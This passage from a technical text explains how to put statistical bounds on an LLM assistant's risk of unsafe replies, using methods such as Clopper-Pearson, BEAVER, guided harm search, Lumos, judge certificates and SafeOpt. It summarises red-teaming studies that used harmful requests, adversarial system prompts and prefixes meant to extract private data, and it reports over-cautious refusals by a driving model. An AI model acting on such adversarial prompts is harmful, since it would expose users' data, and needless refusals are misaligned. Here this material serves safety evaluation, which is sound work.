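The shop might merge its assistant with a model that is better at arithmetic by averaging their weights. Even if both models are safe, the average may not be. Suppose safety requires the product of two weights to be at least 0.5. A model with weights 1 and 1 passes, and so does one with −1 and −1, but their average has weights 0 and 0 and fails. Something similar can happen when two models have the same neurons in a different order. Chen, Wei and colleagues mention research on low-loss paths between separately trained networks, but such a path need not be the straight line that contains their average.

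Models fine-tuned from the same original are better candidates for merging, because their neurons usually still correspond. Peng and colleagues' plots between related models show such merges. When the original Llama 2 chat model was merged with a small share of its harmfully trained version, the result stayed inside the basin, but a larger share moved it outside.

Two models with a common origin can still be far apart. Qwen 2.5 7B and its mathematics version are 1,821 apart in Chen, Wei and colleagues' measurements. An equal merge would lie about 910 from each, more than three times the radius of 251 within which random noise was mostly harmless. But merges of two fixed models all lie on a single line, so the shop can measure the risk at t = 0.1, 0.2 and so on. It could never do this for all the directions that fine-tuning might take.

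## Bounding the risk at one setting

Whichever setting the shop chooses, it must infer the probability of an unsafe reply from a finite number of outputs. Suppose the assistant gives 400 safe replies in a row. Its true risk may be zero, but a system with a risk of 0.5% would also pass this test 13% of the time. A system with a risk of 2% would pass only about 0.03% of the time. The 400 replies are therefore strong evidence against a risk of 2% but weak evidence against a risk of 0.5%.

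### The Clopper–Pearson interval

The Clopper–Pearson interval, named after the two statisticians who published it in 1934, makes this reasoning exact. Suppose x of n independent outputs are unsafe, and let δ be the permitted chance of error, such as 0.05. The upper limit p_U is the risk at which x or fewer unsafe outputs would have a probability of only δ/2:

Σ_{k=0}^{x} C(n, k) · p_U^k · (1 − p_U)^(n−k) = δ/2,

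where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k outputs out of n. The lower limit is the risk at which x or more unsafe outputs would have a probability of δ/2.

An operator who needs only an upper limit can use the whole of δ for it. If no output is unsafe, the sum has a single term and the equation becomes (1 − p_U)^n = δ, so

p_U = 1 − δ^(1/n) ≈ ln(1/δ) / n.

For 95% confidence, ln(1/0.05) is about 3, which gives the rule of thumb 3/n. Splitting δ between two limits raises this to 3.7/n. To show with 95% confidence that the risk is below 1%, the shop needs 299 replies, all of them safe. A limit of 0.1% takes 2,995, and a limit of one in a million takes about three million.

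The 95% means that if many operators use this procedure on many systems, the upper limit will be too low for at most 5% of the systems. This holds only if the operators fix the number of outputs in advance. Suppose the shop finds one unsafe reply among its 2,995, which raises the upper limit to about 0.16%. A total of about 4,740 replies with a single failure would bring the limit back to 0.1%, so the shop may be tempted to continue testing. But a system with a true risk of exactly 0.1% then has two chances to pass, which raises its probability of passing from 5% to about 7.6%.

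The outputs must also be drawn independently from the distribution whose risk the shop wants to bound. Three thousand replies to one prompt bound only the risk of that prompt, r(s, x). To bound the average risk R(s), the shop should draw 3,000 prompts at random and collect one reply to each. Collecting 100 replies to each of 30 prompts is not a substitute. If 1% of prompts always fail and the rest never do, a random sample of 30 prompts has a 74% chance of including no failing prompts, in which case the shop would see 3,000 safe replies from a system with an average risk of 1%.

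### A lower limit when harm is rare

A lower limit on the risk that is above the tolerance α shows that a setting is outside the safe operating region. Ordinary sampling gives a lower limit of zero until it produces a harmful output, because a run of safe outputs is consistent with zero risk. For a prompt with a risk of one in a million, the first harmful output takes a million draws on average.

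In July 2026, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, proposed searching for harmful outputs and adding up their probabilities. The possible responses to a prompt form a tree. Each node is a piece of text, and each branch adds one token. The probability of a response is the product of the token probabilities along its path:

P(y | x) = Π_ℓ p(y_ℓ | x, y_1, …, y_{ℓ−1}).

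The risk of the prompt is the sum of P(y | x) over all harmful responses. Nobody can list them all, but the sum over the distinct harmful responses that the search has found is a lower bound on the risk.

The method uses the model's internal vectors to decide where to look. It takes 64 harmful and 64 harmless responses to the prompt, written by an unrestricted language model, and computes the average internal vector of each group. The difference between the two averages gives a direction associated with harm. The method then gives each unfinished text a score that rises with the text's probability and with how closely its internal vectors point in that direction.

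The search repeatedly takes the unfinished text with the highest score and generates its K most probable continuations. A judge checks each one. If a continuation is already harmful, the software adds its probability to the lower limit and stops extending it. Otherwise, the software adds the continuation to the list of unfinished texts. The search uses half the computing budget, and the software uses the other half to complete the most promising texts by always adding the most probable token.

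The direction associated with harm affects only which texts the software examines. The software adds up probabilities from the unmodified model, so a poor direction lowers the limit but does not make it false. In its second phase, the published pseudocode does not remove a harmful text from the list after counting it. This appears to be a mistake, because the limit is valid only if the software counts each text once.

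Nazeri and colleagues tested each of four harmful requests at five temperatures from 0.2 to 1.0, with K at 10 and 20. Each run had a budget of 1,000 tokens.

| Model and request | 95% Clopper–Pearson interval from ordinary sampling | Highest lower limit from the guided search |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4, ingredients of an explosive for an authorised user | 0 to 0.25–0.28 | 3.1 × 10^−14 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, ingredients of an explosive for a bomb | 0 to 0.04–0.05 | 6.0 × 10^−7 |
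| Llama 3.2 3B, software for breaking into a neighbour's Wi-Fi | 0 to 0.09 | 4.3 × 10^−8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, ways to rob a bank | 0 to 0.09–0.12 | 1.3 × 10^−6 |

Ordinary sampling gave a lower limit of zero in all 40 runs, while the guided search gave a positive lower limit in 38. The guided search found examples of harmful responses, which a developer can use for further safety training. But the size of the risk remains very uncertain. For the bank robbery request at temperature 0.4, it is between about one in a million and one in ten.

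The upper limits are high because 1,000 tokens are enough for very few responses. An upper limit of 0.264 corresponds to 12 responses without a failure. The comparison also favours the guided search, because each expansion counts as one token against the budget, even though scoring the continuations can take up to K further runs of the model.

The lower limits can't show how temperature affects risk. For the bank robbery request, the limit was 1.3 × 10^−6 at a temperature of 0.4 and 1.8 × 10^−8 at 1.0. The true risk may still be higher at 1.0, where the probability may be spread over many responses that the search did not reach.

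The method requires that a response with a harmful beginning be judged harmful whatever follows. The word lists that served as judges in the first three tests meet this condition, but they are crude. A response that named Scapy, a package for general network tasks, counted as harmful even if it warned that hacking is illegal. A judge that considers the whole response might rate it harmless if the model corrects a harmful opening, and the proof does not cover such a judge.

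### Limits from both sides without sampling

The same tree can also give an upper limit on risk. Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, add up the probabilities of safe responses as well as harmful ones. If the software has confirmed safe responses with a total probability S and unsafe responses with a total probability U, the risk of the prompt must satisfy

U ≤ r(s, x) ≤ 1 − S.

The gap between the limits, 1 − S − U, is the probability of everything still unresolved. The limits hold with certainty, so they need no allowance for sampling error.

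BEAVER always works on the most probable unresolved text. If the text is unfinished, one forward pass of the model gives the probability of every possible next token. If it is finished, the judge labels it. BEAVER stops when no remaining text has a probability above a chosen cut-off ε, or when the computing budget runs out.

In a worked example, a user asks a model for a command that lists all files in a folder. The judge forbids commands that delete files or change permissions, among others. On the first forward pass, the model gives "ls" a probability of 0.60, "echo" 0.15 and "rm", which deletes files, 0.12. With ε = 0.08, BEAVER stops after eight passes. By then it has confirmed three safe commands with a total probability of 0.58 and one unsafe command with a probability of 0.09, so the risk lies between 0.09 and 0.42. If the judge is allowed to reject a forbidden command as soon as it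 appears, the lower limit rises to 0.17 and BEAVER needs three fewer passes.

No method of this kind can reach a given cut-off ε in fewer forward passes than BEAVER. A text is never more probable than its beginning, so any method has to expand every unfinished text with a probability above ε, and BEAVER expands only those. This theorem covers only reaching the cut-off, which can still leave a wide gap. For example, a thousand unresolved texts with a probability of 0.0003 each would all be below a cut-off of 0.001, but together they would leave a gap of 0.3.

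Wadhwa and colleagues tested five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on 300 prompts for each of three tasks. Each prompt combined a request with a system prompt designed to make the model misbehave. In the privacy task, a response was unsafe if it contained an email address from a leaked set. In the coding task, it was unsafe if a program for finding security flaws flagged the code. In the toxicity task, it was unsafe if a classifier scored any part of it at 0.5 or more. The table counts a prompt as risky if BEAVER proved its risk was above 10%, as safe if BEAVER proved it was at most 10%, and as open otherwise.

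| Model | Average limits on risk, toxicity | Risky / safe / open, toxicity | Risky / safe / open, coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 9% to 32% | 54 / 142 / 104 | 103 / 54 / 143 |
| Qwen3 30B | 21% to 43% | 93 / 74 / 133 | 97 / 57 / 146 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 61% to 99.6% | 262 / 0 / 38 | 120 / 19 / 161 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 68% to 97% | 281 / 1 / 18 | 117 / 59 / 124 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76% to 98% | 279 / 1 / 20 | 155 / 25 / 120 |

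The average gap for toxicity was 22 to 39 percentage points, depending on the model. For privacy it was 0.4 to 4.3 points, because a model usually has few likely email addresses to choose from but can continue a sentence in many ways. Lowering ε narrows the gap slowly. For Qwen3 4B on the coding task, lowering ε from 0.001 to 0.0001 reduced the gap from 25 to 15 points and raised the average number of forward passes from about 1,160 to 6,130.

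With gaps this wide, BEAVER can show that a prompt is dangerous but can rarely show that its risk is below a tolerance such as 0.1%. Responses in these tests had at most 32 tokens, or 16 in the privacy tests. A furniture shop's assistant writes replies of several hundred tokens, which would leave far more of the probability unresolved.

On the toxicity task, BEAVER identified 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a method based on sampling, with less than a quarter of the forward passes. The sampling method added up the probabilities of the distinct responses it had drawn, so repeated responses added no information. An ordinary statistical test, such as Clopper–Pearson, would have done much better. If a prompt has a risk of 60%, a test on eight sampled responses has about a 95% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that the risk is above 10%. Eight responses of 32 tokens take 256 forward passes,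 while BEAVER averaged about 450 to 595 per prompt on the three riskiest models. But BEAVER's results are certain, whereas a few out of hundreds of statistical tests would be wrong.

A later revision of the paper also compares BEAVER with the guided search of Nazeri and colleagues on 50 prompts for each of two tasks and two models. BEAVER identified between 8 and 47 risky prompts, and the guided search between 6 and 20. These results favour BEAVER for finding risks above 10%, but they don't test the guided search's main purpose, which is to find responses with probabilities of around one in a million. BEAVER would leave such responses unresolved at the cut-offs it used.

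Reasoning models add another source of randomness, the chain of thought sampled before the answer. Wadhwa and colleagues drew 50 chains of thought for each of ten prompts per task and used BEAVER to bound the risk of the answer that followed each chain. For a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, seven of the ten toxicity prompts were risky after some chains and safe after others. A certificate for such a model therefore has to account for sampling error across chains, even if the bounds for each answer are exact.

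### A distribution of prompts

The furniture shop can't run BEAVER on every question a customer might ask, but it can run it on a random sample. Wadhwa and colleagues treated their 300 prompts as such a sample and applied the Clopper–Pearson interval to the number of risky ones. For toxicity, Qwen3 4B had 54 risky prompts, which gave an interval of 14% to 23%, and Gemma 3 12B had 281, which gave 90% to 96%. Only the privacy results support the claim in the paper's introduction that at least 42% of the prompts are risky on all tasks and for all models. The intervals went as low as 27% for coding and 14% for toxicity.

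Only the lower end of these intervals bounds the true share of risky prompts, because the count treats open prompts as not risky. Counting them as risky gives a valid upper limit. Qwen3 4B had 54 risky and 104 open toxicity prompts, and the interval for 158 out of 300 has an upper end of about 58%. The true share is therefore between 14% and 58%, and most of that uncertainty comes from the open prompts.

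Such a statement requires an exact description of the distribution. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents a programming language for writing one. The programmer stores pieces of text in a graph and links those that can go together. A Lumos program then draws random parts of the graph and turns each into a prompt. For example, the graph can link similar harmful questions, so that a random path through it becomes a conversation with several turns. Each run of the program is an independent draw from the same distribution, as the Clopper–Pearson interval requires.

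In one application, Lumos generated driving scenes for two seven-billion-parameter models that answer questions about images, LLaVA 1.5 and Qwen2-VL. The tests used 200 scenes for each of six combinations of task and weather. With 95% confidence, Qwen2-VL's probability of correctly saying that a right turn was possible lay between 78% and 88% in clear weather and between 3% and 10% in heavy rain. Across all the tests, the intervals were 7 to 15 percentage points wide.

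The road was clear in every one of the rain scenes, so each wrong answer was too cautious, although Chaudhary and colleagues describe the result as a critical safety failure. In one example, Qwen2-VL answered that the car should not turn because visibility was poor. The braking test included more dangerous errors, such as when LLaVA answered that the road was clear with a barrier ahead, but its score combined these with needless stops. A certificate for correct answers therefore does not certify safety, and the shop should make sure its judge counts the failures it wants to prevent.

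Lumos can also use BEAVER's limits in place of yes-or-no results. For each of ten email requests, Chaudhary and colleagues added 50 adversarial prefixes, one at a time. The prefixes were random mixes of instructions meant to draw out private data. They then averaged BEAVER's limits over the prompts, with an allowance for sampling error. Across the ten requests, the average lower and upper limits on the risk of revealing a private address were 24% and 48% for Qwen3 4B, and 10% and 61% for Llama 3.2 3B. The limits for each request separately have 95% confidence, but a joint claim about all ten would need a further correction.

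When Chaudhary and colleagues sampled one response per prompt with the models' default sampling options, the Clopper–Pearson interval for the risk was 1% to 6% for both models. Sampling error can't explain such a large difference from BEAVER's figures. A single random response per prompt has the same average risk as the full distribution it comes from, so the two tests must have used different distributions. Chaudhary and colleagues attribute the gap to the default options, which may rule out many of the responses that BEAVER counts. The lower figures are relevant to an operator who uses the defaults, and the higher ones to someone who downloads the weights and can change the options.

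### When the judge is wrong

All the limits so far concern outputs that the judge calls unsafe. Let F be the probability that the judge flags an output and e the probability that it labels an output wrongly. Every output that is truly unsafe is either flagged or wrongly labelled, so the true risk satisfies

R(s) ≤ F + e.

In *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) aim to bound e. They adapt an existing judge model, such as Llama Guard, using n labelled pairs of prompts and responses. An adapted judge usually makes fewer errors on the examples it was trained on than on new ones. PAC-Bayes theory bounds this difference using the adaptation's complexity, measured by the number of bits needed to write it down.

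Short descriptions help because there are few of them. At most 2^80 judges have an 80-bit description, and with enough examples it is unlikely that any of them does much better on the sample than it would on new cases. Let ê be the judge's error rate on the n pairs and K the length of the description in bits (including a few bits to state the length) multiplied by ln 2. With probability at least 1 − δ,

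e ≤ min over λ > 0 of [1 − exp(−(λê + K + ln((2 + √(2n))/δ)) / n)] / (1 − exp(−λ/n)).

For an 80-bit adaptation with an error rate of 10%, the 95% limit is about 27% on the smallest dataset in the study (792 pairs) and 10.7% on the largest (300,567 pairs). With the smallest dataset, the shop could get a tighter limit by holding back half of the pairs as a test set. An error rate of 10% on those 396 unseen pairs gives a limit of about 13%, although the judge would then have fewer examples to learn from.

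Ordinary LoRA adaptations take 0.8 million to 28 million bits on the largest dataset, so the formula gives a useless limit of 100%. Lamb and colleagues reduced the number of bits with LoRA-GT, which trains only a few numbers per layer and rounds them coarsely. On the same dataset, the limits for five judge models with up to 8 billion parameters were 16.9% to 22.6%. Their error rates on test data were 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points higher than with ordinary LoRA.

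A limit of 16.9% is a real guarantee for a judge, but it makes up most of the resulting bound on the risk of the system being judged. If the judge flags none of the shop's 3,000 replies, F is at most 0.1% with 95% confidence, and the true risk is at most 17.0%. This combined bound holds with only 90% confidence, because each of its two parts may fail 5% of the time.

The shop can get a much better limit if it knows how often the judge catches harmful outputs. If the judge flags at least a share c of them, then F is at least c × R(s), so

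R(s) ≤ F / c.

In Gao's comparison with human labels, the dedicated classifier flagged 97.4% of harmful outputs and the weakest general model flagged about 6%. If those rates also held for the shop's assistant and none of 3,000 replies were flagged, the upper bound on the true risk would be about 0.10% with the classifier and 1.7% with the weakest model. Lamb and colleagues' certificate can't provide c, because it combines missed harm and false alarms in one error rate.

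The certificate also requires labelled outputs from the system being assessed. If people have already labelled 3,000 of the assistant's replies and found none unsafe, the shop can bound the risk by applying the 3/n rule to those labels, without using the judge. The certificate is more useful when the judge goes on to check live replies, because it bounds how often the judge will be wrong.

### What each method holds fixed

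All of these results apply to one set of weights. They differ in what else must stay the same:

| Method | Sampling | Prompts | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clopper–Pearson test | Any options, the same for every output | One prompt, or random draws from one distribution | Any, with the same instructions and settings throughout |
| Guided search by Nazeri and colleagues | One temperature and one top-k, up to 128 tokens | One prompt | Gives the same label every time, and a harmful beginning stays harmful |
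| BEAVER, as Wadhwa and colleagues tested it | Temperature 1 without top-p or top-k, up to 16 or 32 tokens | One prompt, or random draws from one distribution | Gives the same label every time |
| Lumos, as Chaudhary and colleagues tested it | Greedy decoding for driving, the range of outputs BEAVER covers for privacy | Random draws from one program | Comparison with a known answer for driving, detection of private addresses for privacy |
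| Judge certificate by Lamb and colleagues | One decoding procedure | One system prompt and one prompt distribution | One adapted judge, compared with labels taken as correct |

If the shop runs its assistant at temperature 0.3 with a top-p of 0.9, BEAVER's published results do not apply to it, even for the same model. The shop could run BEAVER again with the probabilities those settings produce, if it has access to the model's token probabilities. The guided search also needs that access. An operator whose service returns only text has to rely on sampling, with or without Lumos to generate the prompts. The guarantee also stops holding when customers' questions change, even if the shop keeps its assistant the same.

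## Searching many settings and certifying the safe ones

Suppose the furniture shop wants to compare five temperatures, five values of top-p and five fine-tuned versions of its assistant. That makes 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 settings, and each needs its own sample of replies. A sample of 299 replies can show with 95% confidence that a single setting's risk is below 1%, so the shop would need to generate and judge 37,375 replies in total. Two more axes with five levels each would raise this to 934,375.

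Even then, the shop could not trust every pass, because when it runs many tests, some unsafe settings may pass by luck. It has to both choose which settings to test and correct the results for the number of tests.

### Changing several things at once

The plan that needs the fewest tests is to start from the usual setting and change one axis at a time. With five levels on each of three axes, this takes 13 tests and leaves 112 combinations untested. It works well if the effects of the changes add up, but it cannot reveal interactions, where the effect of one change depends on another.

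Consider again an assistant whose replies can open in only two ways, with a refusal or with an unsafe answer. At temperature 1.0 the unsafe opening has a probability of 3% with the original weights and 8% after fine-tuning. Raising the temperature to 1.3 increases these to about 6% and 13%. The shop applies a top-p of 0.9 after temperature, which removes the unsafe opening whenever the refusal has a probability of at least 90%. The resulting risks are:

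| | Temperature 1.0 | Temperature 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 0% | 0% |
| Fine-tuned weights | 0% | 13% |

Fine-tuning and the higher temperature are each harmless alone here, but together they produce a risk of 13%. A team that changed one thing at a time would test only the other three settings and see no failures.

A factorial design avoids this by testing combinations of levels, and a full factorial design tests all of them. A full factorial design also uses the data efficiently for estimating the average effect of each change. Suppose there are three axes, including temperature, with two levels each, and the shop has a budget for 2,400 replies. A full factorial design has eight settings with 300 replies each, so the shop can compare 1,200 replies at the low temperature with 1,200 at the high one. Changing one thing at a time requires only four settings with 600 replies each,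 but the temperature comparison uses only 600 replies on each side. These averages do not certify any particular setting, because an average over four settings can be acceptable even when one of them is bad.

A fractional design tests only some of the combinations. With three two-level axes, the shop could test the original setting and the three settings in which exactly two things have changed. These four tests include every pair of changes, so they would have included the 13% failure above, but they would miss a failure that needs all three changes. With three five-level axes, 25 well-chosen settings out of the 125 include every pair of levels from different axes. A fractional design also makes causes harder to identify. In the four-test design, the apparent effect of temperature is mixed with the interaction between the other two axes, and the shop would need more tests to separate them.

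Studies of language models rarely measure interactions between settings. Jiang and colleagues report the effects of temperature, top-p and top-k separately. Nazeri and colleagues tested combinations of temperature and top-k, but their intervals from ordinary sampling are far too wide to reveal an interaction.

### Finding the boundary with a Gaussian process

If neighbouring settings have similar risks, the shop can run fewer tests by using each result to learn about nearby settings. Level-set estimation does this to sort settings by whether their risk is above or below a threshold h. *Active Learning for Level Set Estimation* (Gotovos et al., 2013) applied it to a lake, where a boat with a sensor had to find the areas with too much algae. Every measurement took time and battery power, so it made sense to choose each location using the results so far.

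The method models the unknown function with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over whole functions in which the values at any finite set of points follow a joint normal distribution. A kernel k(x, x′) states how strongly the values at two points vary together. A common choice for temperature is

k(x, x′) = s² · exp(−(x − x′)² / (2ℓ²)),

where s sets the typical size of the variation and ℓ the distance over which values stay similar. With ℓ = 0.3, the correlation is 0.61 between temperatures that are 0.3 apart and 0.14 between those that are 0.6 apart. An exact measurement at 0.7 would therefore narrow the uncertainty at 1.0 by about 20%, and at 1.3 by only 1%.

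After t noisy measurements y, the process gives every point x a new mean and variance:

μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y,

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k(x).

Here k(x) lists the kernel values between x and the measured points, K contains the kernel values among the measured points, and the σ² inside the brackets is the variance of the measurement noise. The search then repeats four steps:

1. Compute an interval μ(x) ± √β · σ(x) for every unclassified setting, and keep only the part that lies within all its earlier intervals.
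2. Classify a setting as above the threshold if its whole interval lies above h, and as below if the whole interval lies below. An accuracy parameter ε relaxes both rules slightly.
3. Compute the ambiguity of each remaining setting, which is the smaller of the two distances by which its interval extends above and below h.
4. Test the setting with the greatest ambiguity and update the Gaussian process.

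Suppose the threshold is 1% and the intervals after a few tests are as follows:

| Temperature | Interval for the risk | Classification | Ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2% to 0.8% | Below | – |
| 0.8 | 0.4% to 1.9% | Open | 0.6 points |
| 1.0 | 0.7% to 3.5% | Open | 0.3 points |
| 1.2 | 1.4% to 6.0% | Above | – |

The next test is at 0.8. The interval at 1.0 is wider, but most of it already lies above the threshold. *Efficient regime boundary detection in discontinuous simulation models* (2026) describes a simpler rule that picks the most uncertain point, wherever the threshold is. It would choose 1.2, which the shop already knows to be unsafe. The rule in *Active Level Set Estimation for Continuous Search Space with Theoretical Guarantee* (2024) picks the point where the probabilities of lying above and below the threshold are closest to equal. If each interval is centred on the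 mean, this rule also chooses 0.8.

Gotovos and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the search ends with no setting on the wrong side of h by more than ε. An operator who is more concerned about one kind of error should shift h by ε to guard against it. With h = 1% and ε = 0.2 points, a setting with a risk of 1.2% could be classified as safe, so the shop should set h to 0.8% to keep the risk of every setting classified as safe at or below 1%. The guarantee also requires wide intervals. With 125 settings and δ = 0.05, the multiplier √β is about 4.1 at the first test and 5.9 at the hundredth, compared with 1.96 for an ordinary 95% interval.

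The proof assumes that the true function is drawn from a Gaussian process with a known kernel and known noise. Risk can violate this assumption in several ways, for example by changing abruptly. Common kernels such as the one above produce smooth functions, and *Efficient regime boundary detection in discontinuous simulation models* restricts the approach to functions that are at least continuous. But in the two-by-two example, the fine-tuned assistant's risk jumps from 0 to 10% at a temperature of about 1.11. A smooth curve fitted to tests on either side would at best put the boundary in roughly the right place, and would show a gradual rise instead of a jump.

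The noise is also unusual, because each reply is either safe or unsafe. *Look-Ahead Acquisition Functions for Bernoulli Level Set Estimation* (Letham, Guan and colleagues, 2022) develops search rules for such yes-or-no outcomes, which are common in experiments on human perception. The shop could also treat the share of unsafe replies in a batch of 300 as a single measurement. Its standard error would be about 0.6 percentage points at a risk of 1% and 1.3 at 5%, so the noise would vary with the risk.

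A kernel also requires a measure of similarity between settings. System prompts have no obvious one, so testing one prompt may do little to improve a Gaussian process's prediction of another prompt's risk.

### Expanding from a known safe setting

Level-set estimation tests settings on both sides of the boundary. This does no harm when the shop uses a private copy of its assistant, but testing on customers this way would expose some of them to unsafe settings. In *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) introduced SafeOpt, an algorithm that tests only settings that are safe with high probability. They tried it on film recommendations and on electrical stimulation of the spinal cord for rehabilitation, where a badly chosen pattern could cause pain.

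SafeOpt looks for the highest value of a function f without testing any point where f is below h. It needs at least one setting that is already known to be safe. It also needs a Lipschitz constant L, a limit on how much f can change per unit of distance. If ℓ(x) is the lower confidence limit at a safe setting x, then another setting x′ is safe if

ℓ(x) − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h.

For the shop, f could be the share of safe replies. A setting then counts as safe if the upper limit on the risk at x, plus L times the setting's distance from x, does not exceed the tolerance α. Let α be 1% and L be 2 percentage points per unit of temperature. If tests at temperature 0.3 give an upper limit of 0.4%, the remaining 0.6 points allow a step of 0.3, so every temperature up to 0.6 counts as safe. If tests at 0.6 then gave an upper limit of 0.7%, the safe set would grow by another 0.15, to 0.75.

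In each round, SafeOpt identifies two groups of settings within the safe set: potential maximisers, which could still have the highest value of f, and expanders, which could add new settings to the safe set if they tested well. The algorithm tests the setting with the widest confidence interval across both groups, then updates the Gaussian process and the safe set. Under its assumptions, with probability at least 1 − δ, every tested setting is safe and the search ends close to the best value it can reach.

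Those assumptions are that f changes at a rate of at most L, that its norm under the chosen kernel (a measure of how large and irregular it is) stays below a known limit, and that the noise is bounded. The first matters most in the shop's case because a jump in f violates it for any finite L. SafeOpt could therefore move from temperature 1.11 to 1.12 with the fine-tuned weights and reach a risk of 10%.

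SafeOpt can also stop too early. If the settings are 0.1 apart and the upper limit at 0.7 is 0.85%, the remaining 0.15 points allow a step of only 0.075, so the search cannot reach 0.8 even if the true boundary is at 0.9. More replies at 0.7 might help by lowering the upper limit. *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2020) points out that the search cannot cross an unsafe gap to a separate safe region, however much data it collects. The earlier merging example had such a gap, since the average of two safe models was unsafe. The 2020 paper's algorithm avoids this problem but needs a suitable set of safe starting points, and the size of that set grows with the number of axes.

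Having to know the Lipschitz constant L is another practical obstacle, because an operator who doesn't know the risk at untested settings is unlikely to know how fast it can change. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) tuned the flight controller of a small drone with a variant that defines the safe set directly from the Gaussian process's confidence limits. This removes the need for L but makes the result depend entirely on the kernel. *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* takes a similar approach and criticises most existing methods for requiring a finite grid of settings.

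### Searches on language models

Published uses of level-set estimation or SafeOpt on a language model's settings are hard to find, and there may be none. The closest work is on finding one good setting instead of mapping the safe region.

*SafeTune* (2026) searches for settings that make replies less harmful while keeping them relevant to the prompt. The search covers temperature, top-p, top-k, repetition penalty, maximum reply length and three safety-oriented system prompts. It uses an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps the better candidates in each generation and varies them to produce the next. It scores each candidate on five replies, which can separate very good settings from very bad ones but can't establish that a risk is low.

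*Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2025) leaves the model unchanged and searches over combinations of system prompts and content filters. For each combination, it measures the attack success rates for malware requests and for jailbreaks, the rate of harmful replies to innocent requests, and the waiting time. It looks for a combination that balances these measures well, or a set of combinations in which no measure can improve without another getting worse. This could be more useful to the shop than a map of the boundary, since the shop also needs an assistant that answers quickly. But the search doesn't certify the combination it finds, so the shop would still need to test it properly.

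### Learn then Test

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, provide a way to certify many settings without assuming that risk is smooth. Their method treats the question as a series of hypothesis tests. For each setting s_j on a finite list of N settings, the null hypothesis is that the setting is unsafe:

H_j: R(s_j) > α.

The operator collects n independent outputs at the setting and computes a p-value, which measures how surprising the result would be if the hypothesis were true. With x unsafe outputs out of n, a valid p-value is the probability that a setting with a risk of exactly α would do at least this well:

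p_j = P(Binomial(n, α) ≤ x).

If none of the n outputs is unsafe, the p-value is (1 − α)^n. The operator then rejects some of the hypotheses and accepts the corresponding settings as safe. The rejection rule must keep the family-wise error rate, the probability of accepting even one unsafe setting, at or below δ. If it does, every accepted setting has a risk of at most α with probability at least 1 − δ.

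The simplest such rule is the Bonferroni correction, which accepts setting j only if p_j ≤ δ/N. Each unsafe setting then has a probability of at most δ/N of passing, and there are at most N of them, so the probability of accepting at least one is at most δ. This bound holds even if the tests are not independent, so the shop can send the same randomly drawn customer questions to every setting.

The guarantee covers all accepted settings at once, so the shop may choose among them however it likes, even using the same data to decide. It could pick the setting with the most helpful replies, or one well inside the accepted set.

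The method also allows a separate tolerance for each kind of failure. The shop might accept a risk of 1% for rude replies but only 0.1% for dangerous electrical advice. For each setting, the method computes one p-value per kind of failure and uses the largest. A setting passes only if it passes every test, so δ doesn't need to be divided further among the kinds of failure.

### Twenty settings at a tolerance of 1%

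Suppose the shop has narrowed its list to 20 settings and wants 95% overall confidence that every setting it accepts has a risk of at most 1%. The Bonferroni correction requires a p-value of at most 0.05/20 = 0.0025 at each setting. If no reply is unsafe, the required number of replies is the smallest n with

0.99^n ≤ 0.0025,

which is 597. For all 20 settings this makes 11,940 replies. The number per setting rises slowly as the list gets longer. For the original 125 settings it would be 779, or 97,375 replies in total.

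Fixed-sequence testing needs fewer replies. The shop orders the settings before it sees the test data, perhaps from the lowest temperature to the highest. It tests each setting at the full 5% level, which takes 299 safe replies, and stops at the first setting that fails. Testing all 20 takes at most 5,980 replies.

This needs no correction because a false acceptance can happen only if the first truly unsafe setting in the order passes, and the probability of that is at most 5%. All the settings before it are safe, so accepting them is not an error. If it fails, the shop stops testing and never reaches any unsafe settings after it.

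The saving depends on testing the settings in a good order and on settings that pass reliably. If all 20 settings had a true risk of 0.1%, ten times below the tolerance, each would still have a 26% chance of producing at least one unsafe reply in 299, and the first such failure ends the procedure. On average, the shop would certify only about three settings. The Bonferroni plan, with 597 replies per setting, would certify about 11, because a failure at one setting does not affect the others.

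The shop can make the fixed sequence more reliable by planning larger samples and allowing a few failures. With 773 replies per setting, up to three unsafe ones still give a p-value below 5%. Each setting with a true risk of 0.1% would then pass more than 99% of the time, and the shop would have about an 85% chance of certifying all 20. Testing all 20 takes 15,460 replies. A Bonferroni test that also allows three failures needs nearly 1,200 replies per setting. Under either plan, the shop has to fix the sample size in advance, as with a single setting.

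When no single order is obvious, the procedure can start at several places. If the 20 settings consist of four fine-tuned models at five temperatures each, the shop can run one sequence per model and give each sequence a quarter of the permitted error. Each setting then needs 437 safe replies, or 8,740 for all 20. A failure stops only that model's sequence.

Sequential graphical testing is a more flexible version. It first gives each setting a share of δ, and when a setting passes, its share moves to other settings according to rules fixed beforehand. If one of the 20 settings passes and its 0.25% moves to a neighbour, the neighbour's p-value threshold rises from 0.25% to 0.5%, which 528 safe replies are enough to meet.

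Angelopoulos and colleagues compared the rules in a simulation with 1,000 settings, numbered from 0.001 to 1. The risk was below α in the middle of this range and rose towards both ends. With 5,000 data points, α = 0.2 and δ = 0.1, the Bonferroni correction and fixed-sequence testing both certified settings up to 0.56. Accepting every setting whose measured risk was below α allowed settings up to 0.73, but this rule provides no guarantee. A bound designed to hold for the risk of every setting at once, safe or unsafe, certified no settings.

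They also applied the method to a system that finds and labels objects in photographs. Its three adjustable thresholds had 50, 5 and 25 levels, which made 6,250 settings. Each threshold could affect all three error rates they wanted to limit. They used 3,000 photographs for the tests and repeated the experiment with 1,000 random splits of the data. The results stayed within the limits, which were much looser than a safety tolerance of 1%.

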